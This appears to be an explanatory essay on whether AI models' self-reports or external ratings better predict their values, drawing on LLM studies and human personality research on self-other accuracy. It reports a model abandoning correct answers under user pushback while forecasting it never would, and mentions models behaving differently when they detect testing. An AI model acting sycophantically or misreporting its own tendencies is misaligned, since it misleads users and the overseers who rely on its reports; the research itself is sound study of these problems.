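# Model self-reports and external ratings as evidence about AI values

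## What self-reports and external ratings are, and how their accuracy is measured

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and today's chat models are language models trained further as assistants. A chat model will readily describe its own values, for example by writing that it cares about honesty or would refuse to help with a fraud. People and other models can also judge its values from what it does. Developers can test only a small part of the situations a model will encounter, so it matters which source better predicts its behavior.

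The two sources can disagree in ordinary settings. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, 20 per subject. After each answer, they replied as a user that a different option was right, and they counted how many correct answers the model gave up. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. Separately, they described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would give up a correct answer. It answered 0 for every subject, but in the test it did give up correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

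### Values, reports and ratings

A value is a lasting priority that shows in how an agent chooses between conflicting goods across many situations. In the exam test, the goods are being right and being agreeable. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) summarizes a similar view from psychology, in which values are abstract principles that hold across situations and guide trade-offs. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a survey of real conversations with Anthropic's chat model Claude, counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. This looser definition suits a catalogue, but prediction requires a stricter one because a consideration that appears in one reply may not appear in the next.

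A single act is weak evidence of a value. A model that abandons a correct answer may value agreement over accuracy, or it may have been unsure of the answer. Much of the research measures traits, which are stable tendencies such as caution or long-windedness and need not involve a trade-off between good things. Its methods also work for studying values, but its findings apply to them less directly.

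A self-report is a model's or a person's own statement about its traits, values or likely behavior. It can be a rating on a five-point questionnaire scale, a ranking of honesty above loyalty, or a forecast like the one Llama gave. A self-prediction is a forecast that researchers check against what the model then does. Self-predictions are the easiest self-reports to score because the forecast and the behavior are measured in the same unit. Calling a statement a self-report does not imply that it came from introspection. Whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot use, is a separate question.

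An external rating is any judgment of a model's values made by something other than that model: a person, another model or a behavioral test. A rating given on a questionnaire by someone who has seen the subject behave is called an observer report, or informant report. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used several kinds of external rating on 2,500 replies that 25 models gave to everyday requests. Three language models rated every reply for qualities such as caution and verbosity, 151 people rated a subset of 300 replies, and the study also counted words and disclaimers, which didn't require a rater.

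To compare the accuracy of two sources, researchers check both against a criterion behavior, which they have to measure independently of either source. Contreras used the human ratings as his main criterion, so his study can show how far self-reports agree with human raters, but not whether those raters would predict some further behavior better than the models would. A behavioral test is the criterion when researchers check a forecast against it, and an external rating when a developer uses it to predict what the model will do after release.

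Criteria can also mislead, because a model that recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently than it does elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this.

### Why training shapes both

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. In post-training, developers show it examples of good replies and reward the replies they prefer. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model leaves open how complete this account is, and whether post-training also gives models goals that belong to no character.

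Post-training changes how a model describes itself as well as how it behaves. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that Anthropic trained Claude models on a document about Claude's character, and that the models began describing the document before Anthropic had announced it. A model's statement that it is honest may therefore come from the same training that made it honest, or from training that mostly taught it to write such statements.

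A model's self-reports need not match its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar argue that neither pretraining nor rewarding preferred replies gives a model an incentive to track its own tendencies. Similarly, Contreras suggests that post-training produces a coherent "helpful assistant" self-description without tying it to what the model does. Both are interpretations of a gap between self-reports and behavior, and neither study tested the mechanism directly.

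### Getting the order right and getting the level right

The predictive validity of a report or rating is how closely it tracks the criterion behavior. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, forecast and behavior rise and fall together in a straight line, and at 0, they have no linear relation. A correlation ignores the overall level of the forecasts, so a source can score very well and still be badly wrong, as the invented figures below illustrate.

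| Situation | Measured rate | Model's own forecast | Outsider's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| D | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| E | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 5% | 25% |

To calculate r, we subtract the column average from each figure, multiply the forecast and behavior differences in each row, and add up the products. We then divide that total by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. For the model's own forecast this gives 375 / √(1,500 × 100), or about 0.97, so the forecast tracks almost perfectly where the model is more likely to misbehave.

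Its bias, the average of forecast minus measured rate, is −20 points. Its average error, which ignores the direction of each miss, is also 20 points because every forecast is too low. The outsider has a bias of zero and a smaller average error, 16 points, but gives the same forecast for situations A and E. Correlation is strictly undefined for a constant forecast, but Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero.

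Which forecaster is better depends on how the forecasts will be used. The model's ordering is useful for deciding where to put extra monitoring, but its forecasts would dangerously mislead someone deciding whether misbehavior is rare enough to release the model. A known bias is fairly easy to correct. Adding 20 points to each of the model's forecasts cuts its average error to 12, below the outsider's. But finding the size of the bias requires measuring behavior in some situations, and the same correction may not work in new ones.

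Studies have found errors of level. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about impulsiveness, then gave them dilemmas built from the same statements. All the models placed themselves in the lower half of the seven-point scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas on which people were divided. This mismatch is a less exact measure of error than a failed forecast, because a point on an agreement scale has no exact equivalent as a percentage of choices.

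Some of the inaccuracy may come from asking models to answer in numbers. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models' numerical confidence ratings cluster in a narrow high range and only weakly or moderately match the probabilities the models assign to their own words. A model could rank situations roughly correctly and still put its forecasts on the wrong scale.

A model that forecasts little harmful behavior from itself may be flattering itself, or it may underestimate such behavior in every AI system. Blandfort and Pawar therefore add a generic question, which asks about AI agents in general instead of "you", and compare the answers. *This Examined Life*, a study of self-knowledge, describes a similar difficulty in psychology, where someone who rates themselves higher than other people rate them may simply have a rosy view of everybody.

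### What a second source adds

Often a developer already has an outside rating and wants to know whether asking the model is worth the trouble. What one source adds to prediction once another is known is its incremental validity, and a common measure of it is the partial correlation. Write *a* for the correlation between self-report and behavior, *b* for the correlation between outside rating and behavior, and *c* for the correlation between the two sources. Then:

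partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

The product *bc* is the correlation that self-report and behavior would show if the outside rating accounted for their whole connection. For example, if *a* is 0.30 and *b* and *c* are both 0.50, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.75, and the result is about 0.07. The self-report seemed moderately useful alone, but it adds almost nothing to the outside rating. If the two sources were unrelated (*c* = 0), with *a* and *b* unchanged, the result would be about 0.35.

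Blandfort and Pawar, who use the average behavior of other models as their outside source, note that a positive partial correlation does not establish self-knowledge. The model may be drawing on general knowledge about AI assistants that this average does not capture.

The other caution is that the outside rating may be an imperfect measure. Controlling for it then removes only part of what the two sources share, and the rest looks like a contribution from the self-report. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports simulations in which the usual methods, under some conditions, found nonexistent incremental validity nearly 100% of the time. Error rates rose with sample size and were highest when the measures were moderately reliable.

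### The noise ceiling

Measurements of the criterion behavior are also noisy. Suppose a model's true rate of giving up correct answers in some subject is 20%. In a test of 20 correct answers, it would give up four on average, but it could easily give up two or six, for a measured rate of 10% or 30%. Even forecasts that matched the true rate in every subject would not correlate perfectly with these measurements.

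The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that such a perfect forecaster could reach. It depends on the measurement's reliability, which is the expected correlation between two independent rounds of measurement. If each measured rate is a true rate plus unrelated noise, reliability equals the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from true differences, and the ceiling is the square root of reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the same quantity for human ratings. With a reliability of 0.49, the ceiling is 0.70, so an observed correlation of 0.35 is half the ceiling. A single result can still exceed the ceiling by chance because any finite dataset has sampling noise, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes.

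In Contreras's study, the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across five qualities, which limited the correlations to a maximum of between about 0.55 and 0.78. A correlation near zero is informative under ceilings that high, but it is weak evidence about the self-report when the ceiling is very low. Blandfort and Pawar exclude any model-test pair with reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71, and any pair in which the model's behavior never varied. Their rule depends only on the measured behavior, so it cannot favor one forecasting method over another.

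Some researchers also correct the correlation for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. When those reliabilities are small and uncertain, the division can turn a chance result into a large correlation. *Measured or Real? (2026)* recommends correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence ranges, which keeps the correction small.

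### Across models, across situations, across prompts

A correlation between self-report and behavior can measure quite different things in two studies, depending on what each data point represents.

In Contreras's study each point is a model, so the correlation is evidence about which models are more cautious or more honest than others. The study includes 25 models, several of them closely related models from one developer. He estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. *Measured or Real?* also advises giving every model the same set of prompts in such comparisons, because otherwise differences in wording can be mistaken for differences between models.

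Blandfort and Pawar compute each correlation within a single model, and each data point is a situation, such as an exam subject. They want to find the situations in which that model is less honest or less steady. Because each correlation rests on only 7 to 33 situations, they average over many models and tests.

Self-reports can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. Suppose one model forecasts a 5% chance of caving in every situation, another always forecasts 30%, and the second does cave more often. Their self-reports rank the two models correctly but don't show which situations are most likely to make either one cave. Self-reports can also correctly identify the situations where each model is most likely to cave but rank the models wrongly, if the one that forecasts more caving overall actually caves less.

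Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied whether a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior vary together when the prompt and other settings change. For each of 11 models and each task, they compared the two across about 54 settings. They kept the task the same, for instance a card game about risk, and varied the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), the random seed and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). In the card game, a high correlation means that the model tends to play more carefully in the settings where it describes itself as more careful. It does not show that the model is more careful than other models, or that its self-descriptions predict which games it plays less carefully.

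Such agreement can have shallow causes. The prompts in this study presented a policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy even though they had only been asked to evaluate it. When a model does this, it can shift its answers and behavior in the same direction. A model may also follow its own questionnaire answers if they are still in its context. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore ran the comparison both within one conversation and across separate conversations. Using separate conversations removes the influence of the earlier answers but not that of the system prompt, which was the same in both.

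## Self-reports and observer reports of personality in people

Personality psychologists can also use both self-reports and observer reports, and their observers are often friends and relatives who have known the subject for years. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, Simine Vazire gives the example of Laura, who says she is shy although her friends and family say she is not. To find out who is right, someone has to measure Laura's behavior without relying on her account or theirs.

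### Why the criterion must be independent

Many psychologists long doubted that the accuracy of personality judgments could be tested. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter by David Funder in a W. W. Norton textbook, describes a lull in accuracy research from about 1955 to the mid-1980s. Funder attributes the lull mainly to the problem that any test of a judgment seemed to compare one person's opinion with another's. He proposes evaluating a personality judgment like a personality test, by checking whether it agrees with other judgments and whether it predicts behavior. Prediction is the more demanding check because several judges can share a mistake.

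In practice, most researchers relied on self-reports. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports that 70% of the personality-assessment studies published by one journal in 2003 used self-reports alone. It also quotes an anonymous reviewer who thought that the best criterion for someone's personality was that person's own ratings, which would mean that a self-report could never be wrong.

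A less obvious form of the same mistake is to check reports against people's own accounts of their behavior, for example in a diary. Suppose that people differ in how sociable they are, and that some exaggerate their sociability while others play it down. True sociability and these distortions each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Friends' errors also have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with either. Self-reports and friends' reports then each correlate with true behavior at 1/√2, or about 0.71. But if people fill in the diary with the same distortions, their self-reports correlate with it at 1.00 and their friends' reports at only 0.50, even though the two sources are equally accurate.

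Studies with this kind of criterion did favor self-reports. In one that Vazire and Mehl review, by Shrauger and colleagues (1996), people and those close to them predicted whether the person would do things such as forget an appointment or tell a joke that fell flat. People's predictions about themselves were more accurate, but the study checked all the predictions against those same people's own accounts six months later.

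Laboratory studies with outside measures of behavior mostly favored the observers:

- Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) compared reports with coded behavior. The average correlation was 0.44 for observer reports and 0.28 for self-reports.
- John and Robins (1994) had people take part in a group management task and then rate everyone's performance. Their ratings of their peers correlated with psychologists' ratings at 0.84, and their ratings of themselves at 0.58.
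- Levesque and Kenny (1993) found that strangers who had seen someone only briefly predicted that person's extraverted behavior at 0.65, against 0.39 for the self.

These results don't settle the question either. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at home. In the management task, the criterion was the psychologists' judgment, and they could have been impressed by the same things as the peers. Objective life outcomes avoid that problem, and observers have predicted some of them well. Rohrbaugh and colleagues (2004) found that spouses' ratings of how well heart-failure patients could cope predicted survival over four years, even after accounting for the patients' own ratings. But survival, like marriage or getting a job, depends on much besides personality.

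### Four days with a recorder

Vazire and Mehl wanted a criterion drawn from everyday life rather than from self-reports or observer reports. They first confirmed that most people expect self-predictions to be more accurate than predictions by others. They asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict their own everyday behaviors and those of others they know well. The respondents rated self-predictions as more accurate for 24 of 25 behaviors. The exception was laughing, which they thought others could predict about equally well. The average gap was very large, about one standard deviation.

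For the test, 80 students rated how much they did each of these things compared with the average person. Each named three people who knew them well, and 182 of these observers, mostly friends and parents, rated the students on the same behaviors. The students then wore a small audio recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes and produced about 300 usable recordings per person. The students did not know when it was recording. Research assistants noted what the student was doing in each recording. The criterion was act frequency, the percentage of a student's recordings in which a behavior occurred. The researchers dropped five of the original 25 items, mostly because the recorder could not capture them well.

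Over the remaining 20 behaviors, self-reports and observer reports had the same average correlation with the recordings, 0.26. The average for a single friend's reports was 0.23, so having several observers was not the main reason for the observer reports' correlation. The correlations differed widely between behaviors.

| Behavior | Self-report | Combined observer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 0.55 | 0.39 |
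| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Crying | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Only three of the differences between self-reports and others' reports were statistically significant. Self-reports were more accurate for arguing, and others' reports were more accurate for attending class and talking one-on-one. With 20 comparisons, about one significant difference would be expected by chance. The result for arguing is particularly fragile because coders heard arguments in an average of 0.2% of recordings, less than one recording per student. The overall tie is much better supported than either source's advantage on any one behavior.

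Some features of the design favored the self-reports. Students could steer their own behavior over the four days to match what they had just written, and many of the observers lived elsewhere and knew the student in a different setting. The design may also have favored the observers, because they and the coders both see a person from outside. Vazire and Mehl reply that an observer reports a general impression formed over years, which is more like a self-report than like a coder's count of sounds on a recording. Their reply seems right for television and phone calls, where the coders had little to interpret.

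Self-reports and observer reports each added some information about behavior that the other lacked. They correlated with each other at only 0.38 on average, and putting the three averages into the formula for partial correlation gives about 0.18 between either source and behavior, controlling for the other source. Vazire and Mehl's regressions agree. Adding observer reports to self-reports significantly improved prediction for seven of the 20 behaviors, and adding self-reports to observer reports also did so for seven. On average, each addition explained 4% more of the variation in behavior.

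Part of that gain may come simply from adding another noisy measurement. The combined observer reports had an average reliability of only 0.49, so Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about imperfect controls applies. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the best forecast, but it does matter for the claim that people and their observers each have their own insight.

The study also provides little direct evidence about values. A recorder easily picks up laughter and television, but Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that it could not capture acts such as helping someone or showing respect, which take more interpretation and are closer to what people mean by a value.

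### Which traits favor the self and which favor others

If neither source is better overall, it would help to predict which one to trust for a given trait. *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposes the self-other knowledge asymmetry model for this purpose. The model builds on the Johari window, an older diagram that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether others do. It uses two properties of a trait to predict where the trait will fall in the diagram.

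Observability is how visible a trait is to others. People feel their own anxiety, while their friends have to infer it from signs that the person may be hiding. Self-reports should therefore be more accurate than observer reports for traits low in observability. They have no such advantage for talkativeness, which others can easily observe.

A trait's evaluativeness is how good or bad it is to have. People have a lot at stake in whether they are intelligent or selfish, and this distorts how they see themselves. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) quotes Vazire's explanation that it is less threatening to admit that a friend isn't brilliant than to admit it about oneself. Close others should therefore judge a person's highly evaluative traits more accurately than the person does.

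To test this, Vazire collected self-ratings from 165 people, and ratings of each person from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion without an appointed leader, which showed who took charge. They also gave a stern experimenter a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

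Whether people or their friends were more accurate depended on the type of trait, as Vazire describes in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*. Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, which are related to neuroticism. Friends were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. For talkativeness and assertiveness, which are part of extraversion, self-ratings and friends' ratings were equally accurate, and strangers' ratings were about as accurate. Vazire also expects close others to judge overt behavior better than the self does, but the tie on talkativeness and assertiveness doesn't support that.

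The finding on anxiety is stronger than it may look, because self-ratings predicted anxiety better than friends' ratings did, even though the measure was nervousness that an onlooker could see. The broader claim has weaker support. Six traits, two of each type, is a small set for separating the effect of observability from that of evaluativeness, since intelligence and anxiety differ in many other ways.

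Vazire reports that friends often rated participants' intelligence more positively than the participants did themselves, so self-flattery does not explain why the self-ratings were inaccurate. Although the friends' ratings were too high in level, they still put participants in roughly the right order. The self-ratings had almost no relation to the measured results because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. Correcting the self-ratings for average optimism would therefore not have helped.

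Laura and her friends may also disagree because they are judging different things. Vazire suggests that Laura probably likes company and talks a fair amount, but feels anxious while doing so. She bases her judgment on the anxiety, while her friends base theirs on how much she talks. Both could be right, but a questionnaire item that only covers "shyness" would make their answers look contradictory.

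Later tests have given the model mixed support. *Believing in one's abilities* summarizes a series of tests on abilities and reports that others often judged people's verbal intelligence more accurately than the people themselves did, as the model predicts. But for numerical intelligence and creativity, self-ratings and others' ratings were both at least somewhat accurate, and people usually judged their own interpersonal abilities more accurately than others did. The model would predict the opposite for interpersonal abilities, because they are desirable and at least partly visible. Vazire has also tested the model outside the laboratory, using the recorder to compare evaluative behaviors such as bragging with neutral ones such as talking. A grant report on Grantome gives only preliminary results, which suggest that self-reports of evaluative behavior may be inaccurate.

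The model makes no clear prediction for traits that are both hard to see and highly evaluative, such as honesty. Moral traits in general need separate evidence.

### What an observer needs in order to be right

The asymmetry model concerns whether people or their observers judge personality more accurately, while Funder's realistic accuracy model describes how an observer reaches an accurate judgment. This takes four steps, which W. W. Norton's chapter illustrates with someone trying to judge another person's courage.

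1. **Relevance.** The person must do something that reveals the trait, such as running into a burning building to save a family.
2. **Availability.** The observer must be in a position to see it. A rescue next door, out of sight, is no help.
3. **Detection.** The observer must notice it, and may fail to if distracted.
4. **Utilization.** The observer must interpret it correctly, here as a sign of courage.

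A failure at any step prevents an accurate judgment. Funder points out that most attempts to make people better judges address only the last step, by teaching them to reason more carefully. But the failure often happens earlier. For example, employees will hide their mistakes from a boss who gets angry at bad news, and the boss can't make up for that missing evidence by reasoning more carefully.

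The first step is a particular problem for values. An observer who has never seen someone choose between conflicting goods has little evidence about that person's values, however long they have known each other. Funder's chapter cites research by Paunonen and Kam (2014) that found people rate others' behavior more easily than others' beliefs and values.

Situations also differ in how much they reveal. Almost everyone sits quietly on a bus, so an observer learns less there about who is extraverted than at a party. Psychologists call the bus a strong situation because social norms leave little room for people to differ. The situation also matters for traits that appear only under pressure. In one study that Funder cites, observers judged neuroticism more accurately after watching people give a short speech on camera than after watching them in a relaxed setting.

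Observers judge personality more accurately when they see more of a person, but agreement between observers is a poor measure of that improvement. Blackman and Funder (1998) showed judges between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation. Agreement among the judges barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.26, while their agreement with the subjects' self-reports rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder's explanation is that first impressions rest on stereotypes, which judges share and then gradually discard. The change is small, and the study used self-reports as its standard of accuracy, so it shows observers moving toward the subject's own view rather than toward measured behavior.

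The accuracy of a personality judgment may depend more on the person being judged than on the judge. In a study of 380 people, Human and Biesanz (2013) estimated that accuracy varied far more between the people being judged (standard deviation about 0.20) than between the judges (about 0.04). The people who are easiest to judge tend to behave consistently across settings. Even a perceptive observer who knows someone from only one setting will predict their behavior elsewhere badly if it changes a lot with the setting.

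### Closeness, number of observers and prediction

Single studies can test only a few kinds of observer, so *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples covering more than 44,000 people. It sorted the ratings into the "Big Five" traits that most personality research uses: extraversion, conscientiousness, openness to experience, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and agreeableness.

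One of their three meta-analyses compared self-reports with reports from different observers. The figures below are average correlations between a self-report and a single observer's report.

| Trait | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
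| Emotional stability | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy affects how well observers' ratings agree with a person's self-ratings much more than the amount of contact does. Colleagues see a person most days, but for several traits their ratings agreed with self-ratings only slightly more than strangers' ratings did. Spouses' ratings agreed more than parents' did, although parents had usually known the person all their life. Closeness made a large difference for emotional stability, which is hard to see from outside, and a smaller one for extraversion, which strangers can notice quickly.

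An observer's rating can match a person's self-report without being accurate, since both could be wrong and close companions may have heard the person's own account of themselves. Observers can also agree with each other without being accurate. Two strangers' ratings of someone's emotional stability correlated at 0.23 with each other, but at only 0.08 with the person's own rating. Connelly and Ones suspect that some of the agreement between strangers comes from shared stereotypes and from having watched the same few minutes of behavior.

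Even observers who know a person often disagree. Across all types of observer, two reports on the same person correlated at between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the trait. Averaging several reports cancels out part of what is peculiar to each. If *r* is the correlation between two single observers, the reliability of the average of *k* observers is:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation *r* between two observers' ratings is 0.45, roughly the figure for friends and family rating extraversion, the average of five observers' ratings has a reliability just above 0.80. If *r* is 0.30, it takes ten observers to reach that reliability. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between observers, so ten people who share a stereotype will agree closely and still be wrong.

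Agreeableness is the most evaluative of the Big Five traits, but observers agreed on it relatively poorly even when they knew the person well. This complicates the idea that others are the better judges of evaluative traits. Connelly and Ones suggest that a rating of how agreeable someone is depends partly on how much the rater likes them. Vazire's test used four friends to rate each participant, and a single friend's opinion of someone's kindness would be weaker evidence.

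The remaining meta-analysis compared how well both kinds of report predicted outcomes. Observer reports were clearly better at predicting grades. A single observer's rating of conscientiousness correlated with academic achievement at 0.41, compared with 0.25 and 0.18 for self-reports in two earlier meta-analyses. For emotional stability, the correlation was 0.27 for a single observer's rating, compared with 0.22 and 0.00 for self-reports. Self-reports of openness, however, were somewhat more predictive than observer ratings. According to Connelly and Ones, observer reports also predicted job performance substantially better than self-reports did, and improved on predictions made from self-reports alone.

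The size of observers' advantage in predicting grades is uncertain. The self-report figures mostly come from different studies with different students, and few studies had tested observer ratings against grades. Some of the observers were also unusually well placed to judge. A single observer's ratings of extraversion correlated with achievement at 0.35, while self-reports hardly correlated with it, and the highest correlations came from school principals, referees and interviewers. Ratings by friends and classmates did much worse, and some correlated negatively with grades. Connelly and Ones think that what looks like extraversion to a principal may partly be the drive to do well. Principals may also have known the students' grades.

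Self-ratings and other people's ratings of extraversion predicted the first impression a person made on strangers about equally well (0.33 and 0.31). Together with the tie in the recorder study, this suggests that the observers' advantage in predicting grades is limited to certain outcomes and certain observers. Conscientiousness matters in schoolwork, and some adults regularly see its results there, so Funder's first two steps are already met. People also have reason to misjudge themselves on schoolwork.

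### What specialists now agree on

Thielmann, Back, Bleidorn and colleagues (2026) recently sought common ground in *A consensus statement on self-knowledge*. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds to find where its members agree. The panel had seventeen psychologists, including Vazire. Panelists first answered open-ended questions and rated the themes that emerged, then met for three days and answered another survey on the revised themes.

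The panel defined self-knowledge as how accurately people perceive their own fairly stable characteristics and their momentary states. This covers preferences, motivations, personality and behavior. Its members agreed that self-knowledge is largely domain-specific. Someone may judge their own mathematical ability well but have little idea how they will react in an emotional situation, so accurate self-reports in one area are weak grounds for trusting that person's self-reports in another. The members agreed less on whether there is also a general capacity for self-knowledge that makes some people better at it in every domain, and on whether the same processes operate in different domains.

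They also agreed that people can improve their self-knowledge in principle but find it difficult in practice. In the essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire reports trying to help people do this by giving them small amounts of feedback about how others saw them, which did little to change their views of themselves.

The panel was cautious about measurement, which it called a central challenge. The Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), a summary of the work, explains that researchers typically compare self-perceptions with an external standard, such as performance tests or the observations of friends and colleagues. A performance test can show whether a person's self-rating or a friend's rating is closer to the truth. When friends' observations are the standard, any disagreement is treated as an error in the self-rating, just as it was treated as an error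 in the friends' ratings in the diary studies.

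## How well people know their own morality and values

The asymmetry model makes conflicting predictions about honesty, which is both hard to observe and highly evaluative. Friends don't notice a successful lie, but the liar knows about it, so self-reports should be more accurate. However, few people like to think of themselves as dishonest, which should make observers more accurate. Many values raise the same problem. A colleague can see that someone stayed late to help, but not what that person gave up to do it, and almost everyone would like to be helpful.

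### Why both judges have trouble

People know far more than observers do about their own actions, motives and circumstances. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, point out that a partner, a coworker and a teacher each see someone in only a few settings. They think this matters more for honesty than for compassion, since an observer can detect a lie only by knowing the truth and noticing that the person has misrepresented it. They also say that the information gap is wider for some moral traits than for others, citing *Seeing is Knowing* (Thielmann, Zimmermann, Leising and Hilbig, 2017), a study of how accurately self-reports and observer reports predict prosocial and moral behavior.

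The extra information people have about themselves can also mislead them. Someone who meant well may give themselves credit for their intentions, while an observer has to judge them by their actions.

Observers also have biases. According to the research that Sun and Schwitzgebel review, people tend to nominate observers who think well of them. Observers judge more accurately when they know the person well and less accurately when they like the person, but those who know someone well usually like them too. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples and about 33,000 people, found almost no average difference between self-ratings and observers' ratings on the Big Five. Friends may therefore rate people as generously as people rate themselves.

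Sun and Schwitzgebel suspect that less moral people sometimes rate their own morality higher than more moral people rate theirs, because more moral people may hold themselves to higher standards and notice more of their own faults. They cite a study by Sedikides and colleagues (2014) in which prisoners rated themselves above the average community member on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. This result makes their suspicion plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the prisoners would also have to rate themselves higher than more moral people rate themselves.

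Raters may also disagree about what morality is. Two observers who agree on the facts about someone can rate that person's morality differently if only one of them cares about respect for authority. Questions about particular acts, such as returning extra change, avoid much of this disagreement and are easier to check.

### Moral behavior in daily life

People agree to some extent with their close acquaintances about their own moral character. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* surveyed pairs who knew each other well about guilt proneness and honesty-humility, a trait that includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. It found moderately high agreement, even after accounting for people's tendency to assume that their acquaintances resemble them. Both traits correlated with delinquency, unethical decisions and misconduct at work, whether people rated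 themselves or their acquaintances rated them.

*Self-other agreement and criterion-related validity of moral pride and hubris* found that self-reports predicted some outcomes better and observer reports predicted others better. But the person or the observer also reported the outcomes, so they were not an independent test of either kind of report.

*Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (Bollich, 2016), a Washington University dissertation, compared self-reports and peer reports of moral behavior with audio recordings. In the study, 216 undergraduates reported on their own moral behaviors, and 982 peers, up to five per student, confidentially reported on the same behaviors. The students wore a small audio recorder for several days, and research assistants coded the recordings for acts such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. Self-reports and peer reports agreed moderately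 with each other, but neither corresponded well to the recorded behavior.

This result would be strange if the students and their peers agreed only because both tracked the student's behavior. If their ratings correlated at 0.40 and were equally accurate, each would have to correlate with behavior at about 0.63, the square root of 0.40, for behavior to explain all of the agreement. The students and their peers may instead have shared an idea of the student's character that had little to do with how often the student said thank you.

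The recordings may also have been a poor measure. Someone whose friends had a good week has few occasions to express sympathy, and a few days of short recordings can miss the occasions that do arise. This could lower the noise ceiling so much that even an excellent judge would appear inaccurate. Vazire and Mehl's recorder study had the same problem measuring arguing. Bollich's results are a reason to distrust both sources on everyday kindness, but they don't favor either one.

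### Forecasting one's own good deeds

Most people think they are more likely than their peers to act generously, and they cannot all be right. They may underestimate their peers or overestimate themselves. Four studies in *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) found that the error was mostly in how people judged themselves. People overestimated how likely they were to act generously or selflessly, while their predictions about others were considerably more accurate.

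*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives figures from this research and from Dunning's later work with Emily Balcetis. The daffodils were for an American Cancer Society charity drive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or betray the other for personal gain. In the helping study, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one person or a group of three.

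| Behavior | Forecast for self | Forecast for others | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping pick up the pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping pick up the pieces, in a group | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

The forecasts for others were also too high in every case, by more than 20 points for helping. People were better at forecasting how the situation would change others' behavior. They expected the presence of a group to reduce others' helping by 22 points, and the actual reduction was 27, but they expected it to make almost no difference to their own.

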